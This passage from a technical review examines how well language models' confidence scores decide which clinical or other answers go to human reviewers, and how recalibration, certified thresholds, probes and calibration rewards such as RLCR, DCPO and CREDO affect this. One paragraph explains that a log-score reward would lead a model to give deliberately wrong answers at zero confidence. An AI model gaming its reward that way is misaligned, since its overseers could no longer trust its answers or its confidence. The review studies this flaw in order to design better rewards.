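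| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatments given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the model's wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. When clinicians knew the model had abstained, they missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw its wrong predictions, and significantly more often than when they worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues point out that for respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

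The researchers suggest that when the model showed no prediction for a diagnosis, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction didn't mean this. The diagnoses with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, where people saw either the whole AI output or none of it, deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. A hospital might therefore do better to hide all of the model's predictions for a patient when it is unsure about one, but this study didn't test that.

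Experience with decision support tools may help clinicians when a model abstains. When the model abstained, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

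The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the differences. The study also used written cases and a conventional prediction model instead of a language model. The study is good evidence that people don't treat an abstention as if no AI were involved, but the size of the effect may differ in a hospital.

These results reduce the benefit of the 200 reviews. If reviewers corrected 55 percent of the errors they received, they would make 33 corrections a day with the useful score, instead of 60, and 11 with random review. These figures leave out any right answers that reviewers could change to wrong ones.

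A saturated score causes a different harm when clinicians see the model's answers. The system can no longer use the score to choose which predictions to withhold, so it shows the wrong ones along with the rest. This puts clinicians in the situation shown in the middle column, where accuracy was lowest. Training clinicians may not prevent this. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues in which biased or overconfident output from a language model reduced physicians' accuracy even though they had been taught AI literacy.

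### Medical questions give cascades little to work with

A clinic could try to reduce its reviewers' workload by putting a larger model between the small model and the reviewers. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this design with Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on school science questions and two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They compared the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation with the gain from sending every question to the large model.

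Their most efficient signal on the science questions was a form of P(True) in which the large model judged the small model's answer. It made the cascade 118 percent more cost-efficient on the easier questions and 38 percent more on the harder ones. It raised cost-efficiency by 6 percent on MedQA and lowered it by 4 percent on MedMCQA, both within the margin of error. When the small model checked its own answers, the cascade did no better than the large model alone on either medical set.

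They also simulated the full system, with a person as the last stage, and set the penalty for an error at ten times the penalty for a referral to the person. The cascade had a lower total penalty than either model alone on MedMCQA, but showed no clear advantage on MedQA. The simulation assumed the person was always right, which is generous compared with the 55 percent accuracy in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

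Other signals can work better on medical questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten instruction-tuned models on 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties. Semantic entropy over ten samples gave the best overall combination of calibration and discrimination, and it performed well in nearly all the models, including the smallest. Huang and colleagues had found almost no signal in the semantic entropy of their instruct models. One possible reason the results differ is that Testoni and Calixto shuffled the answer options before every sample. A model that guesses by position then gives different answers, even if it would have given the same one each time with the options in a fixed order.

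The operator would still need to check each department separately. Llama-3.1-70B answered 92.5 percent of the clinical psychology questions correctly but 34.2 percent of those on speech and language pathology. Calibration and discrimination also varied with the specialty and the type of question. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had the best discrimination of the models compared but was among the worst calibrated, so its scores could work well for selecting cases for review but would mislead a doctor who read them as probabilities.

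*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about medical images. Agreement among a model's sampled answers was better calibrated than its stated confidence, and no prompting strategy consistently improved calibration. So a clinic shouldn't assume that another model that reads scans directly will give fairly well calibrated probabilities just because ConfTriage does.

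### Post-training's effect in the clinic is an inference

None of these studies measured post-training's effect on confidence in a working clinic. ConfTriage used commercial and open models that were already post-trained, as did Testoni and Calixto. Fanconi and van der Schaar use "base model" to mean the smaller model in the first stage of their cascade, not a model that hasn't been post-trained. These results show how good the confidence signal is in particular models, but not how much of it post-training removed.

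In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained two medical models that read images, Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma 1.5 4B, with GRPO on questions about medical scans. After this training, the models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers were right. Classifiers that read the models' internal states predicted this substantially better on the same answers, so the internal states contained information about correctness that the stated confidence didn't convey. However, the training questions came from a benchmark, and both models had already gone through other post-training.

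Xie and colleagues also raise a problem specific to scans. A model can be confident because the wording of a question suggests an answer, whatever the image shows. They propose replacing the image with a real one from another patient with a different correct answer, and checking whether confidence drops when the model's answer becomes wrong. An ordinary AUROC can miss this problem if the easy questions are also the ones whose answers can be predicted from their wording.

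The best controlled evidence comes from outside medicine. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models and their instruct versions to report confidence in three ways, and the instruct versions were significantly worse calibrated in all three, with or without the chat template. It is reasonable to expect a similar loss of calibration on clinical questions. But we won't know how large the loss is, or whether it also affects the ranking that decides which patients a doctor sees, until someone runs a base model and its post-trained version on the same clinical cases.

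### Triage errors that come from the answer format

A model's error rate can depend on the answer format a benchmark requires. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) starts from a published test in which a language model recommended too little care in 51.6 percent of emergency cases. The model had to answer that test with one of four letters, which stood for options ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

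Three open models each received the same 60 patient descriptions twice, once with four answer options and once with a request for a free-text answer. Only the instructions about the answer differed. Free text raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but lowered it by 10 points for the 12-billion-parameter version and by 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B. The Qwen difference is only four cases and could easily be chance.

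Larger models can show the effect too. In an earlier experiment by the same group on an emergency asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the right level of care in every run when they could answer freely, but in 0 to 24 percent of runs when they had to pick a lettered option. Two Claude models showed no such drop.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the three open models' internal activations to find where the difference arises. The classifiers could distinguish emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats while the models read the patient's description, but that information was weaker at the point where the model picks a letter. A letter's token probability may therefore reflect the question's format as well as the model's clinical judgement, and would then be a doubtful signal for deferral.

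Some of the larger Gemma's free-text answers were conditional, recommending the emergency department above a certain blood pressure and a clinic visit below it. The main scoring converted each of these answers to a single letter, which dropped the condition. A nurse could use the condition to decide which measurement to take next, and a triage system could treat such an answer as a deferral.

Other benchmarks suggest the opposite bias. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians and found that the models recommended unnecessary care more often. In a clinic with 200 reviews a day, that bias would fill the queue with patients who don't need review, while a bias toward too little care would keep urgent patients out of it. An operator can't tell from a published benchmark which problem a particular system will have.

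The way patients write also affects the models' accuracy. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority decision on 91.7 percent of the original cases, slightly more often than the individual physicians did. Rewriting the patient's message in more emotional or colloquial language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points. Some rewrites might have changed the medical facts, so a second analysis kept only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. A threshold set on tidy case descriptions may therefore let through more errors on real patients' messages.

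### Human oversight without a test of the signal

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The article doesn't mention a confidence score or require anyone to test one.

Tang and Chen read too much into Article 14 when they list it among the documents under which developers should describe calibrated uncertainty and deferral behaviour. They also cite a 2026 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency is asking for feedback, so the paper can't oblige a manufacturer to show that a confidence signal works. Under guidelines for publishing medical prediction studies, researchers should report calibration,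 but those guidelines apply to journal articles, not products in use.

A hospital could therefore give its reviewers full power to override a model and still send them cases picked almost at random. To know whether oversight works, the hospital would have to measure how many of the model's errors reach a reviewer and how many of those the reviewer corrects.

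## Ways to restore a usable confidence signal

When a model's confidence scores become unreliable, an operator can rescale them, test for a safe threshold, or look for a better signal in the same model. A developer can retrain the model to report its confidence more accurately. Which repair helps depends on whether the scores still separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Rescaling the scores

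Recalibration replaces each score with a new one, using a rule that the operator fits on answers already marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling fits a single number, T. For a stated confidence c,

new score = σ(log(c / (1 − c)) / T).

Setting T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. Platt scaling, which ConfTriage used, also adds a constant, so it can shift all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression, which Kotte used, replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score, and merges neighbouring scores wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises.

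Suppose a model gives 400 answers at four levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Right answers out of 100 | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 72 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Temperature scaling reduces the ECE from 0.21 to 0.08. Isotonic regression reduces it to zero, though only on the cases used to fit it.

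With the earlier threshold of 0.96, the original scores would release the 100 answers at 0.99, and the 10 errors among them would cost 1,000 units. Both new scores are below the threshold, so those answers go to review, which costs 400. Recalibration saves money here by showing that no group is safe to release. It can't separate the 90 right answers in the top group from the 10 wrong ones, because all 100 have the same original score and a rule that uses only that score must give them the same new one.

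Temperature scaling also can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, which matters for weak models. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets, even where accuracy was close to chance.

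Gemma 3 1B, for example, answered 25.5 percent of the ARC questions correctly. The best temperature reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262 but left its confidence just above 0.5. Platt scaling reduced ECE to 0.030, bringing the model's confidence close to its true accuracy. But the AUROC was only 0.516, so the recalibrated confidence was almost useless for choosing which answers to release.

Isotonic regression leaves an operator fewer places to set a deferral threshold. It reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, and sometimes to one, while Platt scaling kept every level.

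### Reading the probabilities behind a stated number

Some ties arise only because the model has to write its confidence as a number. When a model writes "0.9", it has chosen the digit 9 from a distribution over digits. If 9 had a probability of 0.6, 8 had 0.3 and 5 had 0.1, the expected confidence is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.83.

Another answer with the same written rating might have an expected confidence of 0.89, so this method can separate answers that recalibration can't.

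*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* tested it on Qwen3-8B. On seven sets of mathematics problems, average AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.765 for the starting model and from 0.775 to 0.864 for a version trained with GRPO. Neither model needed further training. ECE hardly changed for the GRPO version, so an operator would still have to recalibrate the scores or set the threshold on labelled cases. The method also needs the token probabilities where the model writes its rating, and many newer commercial models don't return them.

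### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that looks safe on a small labelled set may owe its low error rate to luck. Shen's procedure allows for this:

1. The operator collects labelled cases (200 per question set in the study) and treats every confidence level that appears as a candidate threshold.
2. For each candidate, the operator counts the n answers at or above it and the k errors among them.
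3. The operator calculates U, an upper limit on the true error rate, called the Clopper-Pearson bound.
4. The system uses the lowest threshold for which U is within the target. If there is none, it defers every case.

U is the error rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors in n answers would be δ/m, where δ is the accepted risk of a false guarantee (5 percent in the study) and m is the number of candidate thresholds. Dividing by m accounts for the operator choosing a threshold after seeing the results.

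Strict targets therefore require many labelled answers. As calculated earlier, an operator needs 74 released answers without an error to establish an error rate below 4 percent at a threshold fixed beforehand. With 20 candidate thresholds, the number rises to 147. A threshold that releases all 200 labelled answers can have at most 24 errors to meet a 20 percent target and 8 to meet a 10 percent target.

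At a target of 20 percent, Shen found a qualifying threshold for only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set:

| Model and question set | Error rate if it answers everything | Coverage with the certified threshold | Error rate with the certified threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

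In the two ARC cases, the procedure mostly confirmed that the model was accurate enough to answer nearly every question. TruthfulQA was the only case where the confidence score made much difference. No combination qualified at a target of 10 percent.

When no threshold qualifies, every case goes to a person. Shen considers this a useful result because it prevents the release of answers that nobody has shown to be safe. A model can fail to qualify without being too weak. Gemma 3 12B failed on ARC although it was right 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 87.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. More labelled cases might have changed that result, but they would not help Gemma 3 1B, whose error rate is far above the target at any useful threshold.

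The guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the labelled ones. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20 percent limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. An operator therefore needs a new certificate for each task and after each model upgrade.

The labelled set also has to be sound. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right answer was the first option in all 817 questions, so Shen shuffled the options before testing. Otherwise, a model could have earned a certificate just by favouring the first option.

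### Borrowing a signal from the base model or the activations

If the scores themselves are uninformative, the operator needs another source of confidence, such as the base model. Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted errors much better in base models than in their instruct versions. An operator could let the instruct model answer, sample the base model on the same question, and defer when the base model's samples disagree.

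Using a base model's disagreement to predict an instruct model's errors requires the base model's weights, which companies seldom provide for commercial models, and enough computing power to run both models. The benefit is also uncertain, because Huang and colleagues tested how well a base model's disagreement predicts its own errors. It may predict the instruct model's errors less well, especially on questions that post-training taught the model to answer.

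A probe on the model's internal activations takes much less computation, but the operator needs access to the activations and a set of labelled answers, and must refit the probe after every update. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 billion to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions more accurately, then compared their confidence signals before and after. In Llama-3.1-8B, token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often lost much of their AUROC. The AUROC of a probe refitted to the trained model's activations changed much less.

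Probes and classifiers work less well on unfamiliar tasks. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR, then trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether the first model's answers were right. It also tried a linear probe. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) ran a similar test with an external confidence estimator. The table gives the AUROC on tasks similar to the training tasks and on new ones.

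| Study and estimator | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, second model, multi-step factual questions | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Damani and colleagues, linear probe, multi-step factual questions | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Damani and colleagues, second model, mathematics | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Damani and colleagues, linear probe, mathematics | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Lee and Lee, external estimator for Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.51 |
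| Lee and Lee, external estimator for Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.83 | 0.57 |

A hospital or bank that regularly handles similar cases could still use such a classifier if it trains the classifier on its own cases and retests it when the cases change.

Ma and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations so much that later repairs fail. They trained a classifier on token statistics from the GRPO version of Qwen3-8B, and its average AUROC was 0.575, well below the 0.749 of the model's ordinary token probabilities. But their classifier didn't use the internal representations as input, and the classifiers and probes in the other studies often did better on familiar tasks.

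### A reward for accurate confidence

A developer can make confidence part of the training reward. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (q − z)².

The second term is the Brier score for that answer.

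| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual RLVR reward | 1 | 0 |
| RLCR, confidence 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| RLCR, confidence 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Stating a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.5 adds 0.24 to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts 0.56 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 70 percent. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance p of being right, and it is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model gets the highest expected reward by also choosing the answer most likely to be right.

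Not every calibration score has this property. Suppose the reward replaced the Brier term with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model's best answer had a 50 percent chance of being right and the model reported that confidence accurately, its expected reward would be 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0, so the model would do better by giving one whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. With the Brier term, the honest answer at 50 percent receives 0.25 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer still receives 0.

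Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer the questions. ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with ordinary RLVR, and the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.69 with RLCR and 0.50 with RLVR. Accuracy was 62.1 percent with RLCR and 63.0 percent with RLVR. On six other question sets, ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with RLVR. This is a large improvement, but an average error of 21 points is still too large for a threshold calculated directly from costs.

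RLCR's advantage for deferral on familiar questions is smaller than these figures suggest. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's token probabilities were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but their AUROC was 0.72, slightly above that of RLCR's stated confidence. An operator with access to those probabilities could have set a threshold on labelled cases and done about as well without retraining. On the other question sets, RLCR ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60.

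Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its output fell from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that a reward combining accuracy and calibration has to trade one against the other. They consider an overconfident model whose right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Making the right answers more frequent improves accuracy but also raises average confidence. Lowering average confidence would mean making those answers less frequent. They conclude that the gradients for accuracy and calibration push the model's weights in opposing directions.

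The conflict appears in this proof because the formula for the calibration gradient treats accuracy as fixed, but training can change accuracy. Suppose half the model's answers to a question are right, with a confidence of 0.9 for the right ones and 0.8 for the wrong ones. Average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 above accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60 percent, average confidence rises to 0.86 and the gap shrinks to 0.26, so better accuracy has improved calibration. If calibration error is the squared gap and accuracy can change, the two gradients are never opposed for an overconfident model under the proof's other assumptions.

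A combined reward can still interfere with learning, because GRPO gives every token in a sample the same advantage. Suppose all eight sampled solutions to a problem are right, but seven include a confidence of 0.9 and one includes 0.5. The usual correctness reward is the same for all eight, so the model doesn't change. Under RLCR, the eighth sample gets a reward of 0.75 while the others get 0.99, so GRPO makes its whole text less likely, including the correct solution.

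Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, prevents this by training the confidence tokens separately from the reasoning and answer tokens. The advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens depends only on whether the answer is right. For the confidence tokens, it depends on how far the stated confidence is from a target, which combines whether that answer is right with the share of right answers in its group. The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3-8B, using stated confidence throughout.

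| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO matched the accuracy of the GRPO model, which reached 60.4 percent when it didn't have to state a confidence. DCPO also lowered ECE from 0.435 at the untrained starting point to 0.128, but RLCR achieved nearly all of that reduction. DCPO improved on RLCR mainly in accuracy, by 4.3 percentage points. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and ECE rose to 0.258, which supports the idea that shared advantages cause harm.

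The proof that DCPO's confidence reward leads to calibrated confidence assumes a scoring rule whose expected score is highest only at the true probability. DCPO instead uses the absolute distance from the target, which doesn't meet that condition. For example, if six of eight answers are right and the target gives equal weight to the individual result and the group's accuracy, the target is 0.875 for the right answers and 0.375 for the wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish them should output a confidence of 0.75, but 0.875 gets a higher average reward.

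*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* retrained Qwen3-8B with DCPO and found no improvement in calibration on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.217 compared with 0.199 for GRPO. The weakness in the reward might contribute, but the training settings also differed from those of Ma and colleagues.

Results for RLCR are more consistent. The table compares it with RLVR, which rewards only correctness, using the models' stated confidence on tasks like those in training. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B.

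| Study | Model and task | Accuracy, RLVR → RLCR | ECE, RLVR → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.372 → 0.139 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.199 → 0.159 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.315 → 0.145 |
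| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |

Calibration improved in every study. Accuracy often fell slightly, but not always, with changes ranging from −2.4 to +1.1 percentage points.

### Newer training methods

Three methods from September and October 2026 try to improve on RLCR in different ways.

**CREDO**, from *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, replaces the written number with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The model's confidence is the high-confidence token's share of their combined probability. Because this share varies smoothly with the model's weights, training can adjust it directly, without sampling ratings and rewarding the good ones. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose correctness differs most from the model's confidence, such as wrong answers given with high confidence.

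**CalibSFT** is a fine-tuning step that Wang and colleagues used before reinforcement learning to make Qwen3-8B state a wider range of confidence. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set each answer's confidence target halfway between its own result and the model's success rate on the question. They then chose equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it can learn to assign low confidence to bad solutions without learning to produce them.

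In **RL-ARC**, from Lee and Lee, the model rates its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer separately. For a right answer, the reward falls if the two ratings differ. For a wrong answer, the reward falls further if the model was confident in its reasoning.

The table compares each method with the RLCR results for Qwen3-8B reported in the same study. All the models were trained on mathematics. The new tasks were programming for CREDO and various factual and reasoning questions for the other two methods.

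| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | 68.2% → 75.2% | 0.159 → 0.103 | 50.2% → 50.4% | 0.228 → 0.138 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 65.3% → 67.2% | 0.145 → 0.086 | 44.0% → 45.7% | 0.312 → 0.182 |
| RL-ARC | 66.0% → 66.1% | 0.16 → 0.15 | 51.0% → 51.6% | 0.22 → 0.17 |

The rows don't show which method is best, because the training data and tests differ. All three improved calibration on new tasks without losing accuracy, but ECE on those tasks was still between 0.138 and 0.182. An operator with a new kind of case would still need labelled examples to set the threshold.

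CREDO has the strongest results for deferral. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.933, compared with 0.831 for RLCR. It also gave an operator 372 possible thresholds, while RLCR gave 15 and DCPO 22. In the most confident half of each model's answers, 98.6 percent were right with CREDO, 95.8 percent with DCPO, 95.2 percent with RLCR and 92.7 percent with GRPO. At the earlier prices, CREDO is the only one of the four methods for which releasing that half costs less than reviewing it.

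A simpler method may provide much of this benefit. In a single run, the same study trained a model with ordinary GRPO and added a small output layer that learned to predict whether each answer was right. On mathematics, the model's ECE was 0.106 and its AUROC was 0.902, compared with 0.094 and 0.933 for CREDO in the matching run. CREDO's larger advantage was in accuracy, 75.3 percent to 70.2 percent. With either method, the developer must give operators access to the score.

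CalibSFT without subsequent reinforcement learning lowered ECE on new tasks from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. A developer who stopped after fine-tuning and checked only ECE would have released a model that was worse at choosing cases to defer.

RL-ARC shows a similar difference between calibration and ranking. On new tasks, Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.66 with RLCR and 0.69 with RL-ARC. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC stayed at 0.54, although its ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.16, so the smaller model's confidence ratings became better calibrated but not much more useful for selecting answers.

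These are research experiments on fairly small open models. Some CREDO researchers work in Alibaba's Qwen business unit, but that doesn't show that Alibaba uses the method in its released models.

### Training a model to abstain or selecting its answers afterwards

A developer can also train the model to decline questions itself. TruthRL, one such method, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Alternatively, the developer can train the model only to answer well, then use a separate confidence score to decide which answers to release. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on three factual question sets.

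Zhang and colleagues adjusted the separate score's threshold until both systems answered the same share of questions, because comparing error rates alone would be misleading. A model that answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of them right has a lower error rate than one that answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. But the second model might also reach 99 percent if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about.

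At equal coverage, an average of 26.9 percent of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with 31.3 percent when semantic entropy was used to select answers from the starting model. The starting model would have got 84.3 percent of the questions withheld by TruthRL wrong, and 84.6 percent of those withheld by semantic entropy. TruthRL therefore made fewer errors because training had also improved its answers, not because it was better at recognising its errors.

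One approach, called TAPS, trains a model for accuracy first and then selects which of its answers to give. With a probe as the confidence score, TAPS had an average error rate of 26.0 percent when it answered the same share of questions as TruthRL. Across three versions of TruthRL, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its advantage came from Qwen3-8B, and it did slightly worse than TruthRL on average on the two older instruct models.

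The larger difference is that coverage, the share of questions answered, is harder to control in a model trained to abstain. Such a model has one natural coverage, and changing the reward hardly moved it. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, lowering TruthRL's reward for an abstention from 0.5 to −0.5 raised coverage only from 76.7 to 79.1 percent. On PopQA, the same change made Llama-3.1-8B answer fewer questions instead of more.

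With TAPS, the operator can move the threshold without retraining. The table applies the earlier prices to Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. It assumes that reviewers correct every error they see, and it excludes the cost of sampling.

| System | Coverage | Error rate among released answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, abstention reward of 0 | 78% | 15.4% | about 12,900 |
| TAPS with semantic entropy, stricter threshold | 46% | 2.1% | about 3,100 |
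| Review everything | 0% | none released | 4,000 |

TruthRL isn't bad at its own coverage, where TAPS with the same signal had an error rate of 15.7 percent. But that coverage is far too high for an operator with these costs. The operator could add a separate confidence score to TruthRL and withhold more answers, but the score can't recover answers that the model declined to give. If reviews became more expensive or errors less serious, the operator could also move TAPS back towards answering everything.

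TAPS depends on a confidence signal that still works after accuracy training, but that training weakened some signals. The training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every combination of model and question set. The area under the risk-coverage curve improved in 28 of 36 cases. In the other eight, the signal became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, and this outweighed the gain in accuracy. An operator who receives a newly trained model should therefore refit the probe or choose the confidence signal again before relying on the better accuracy.
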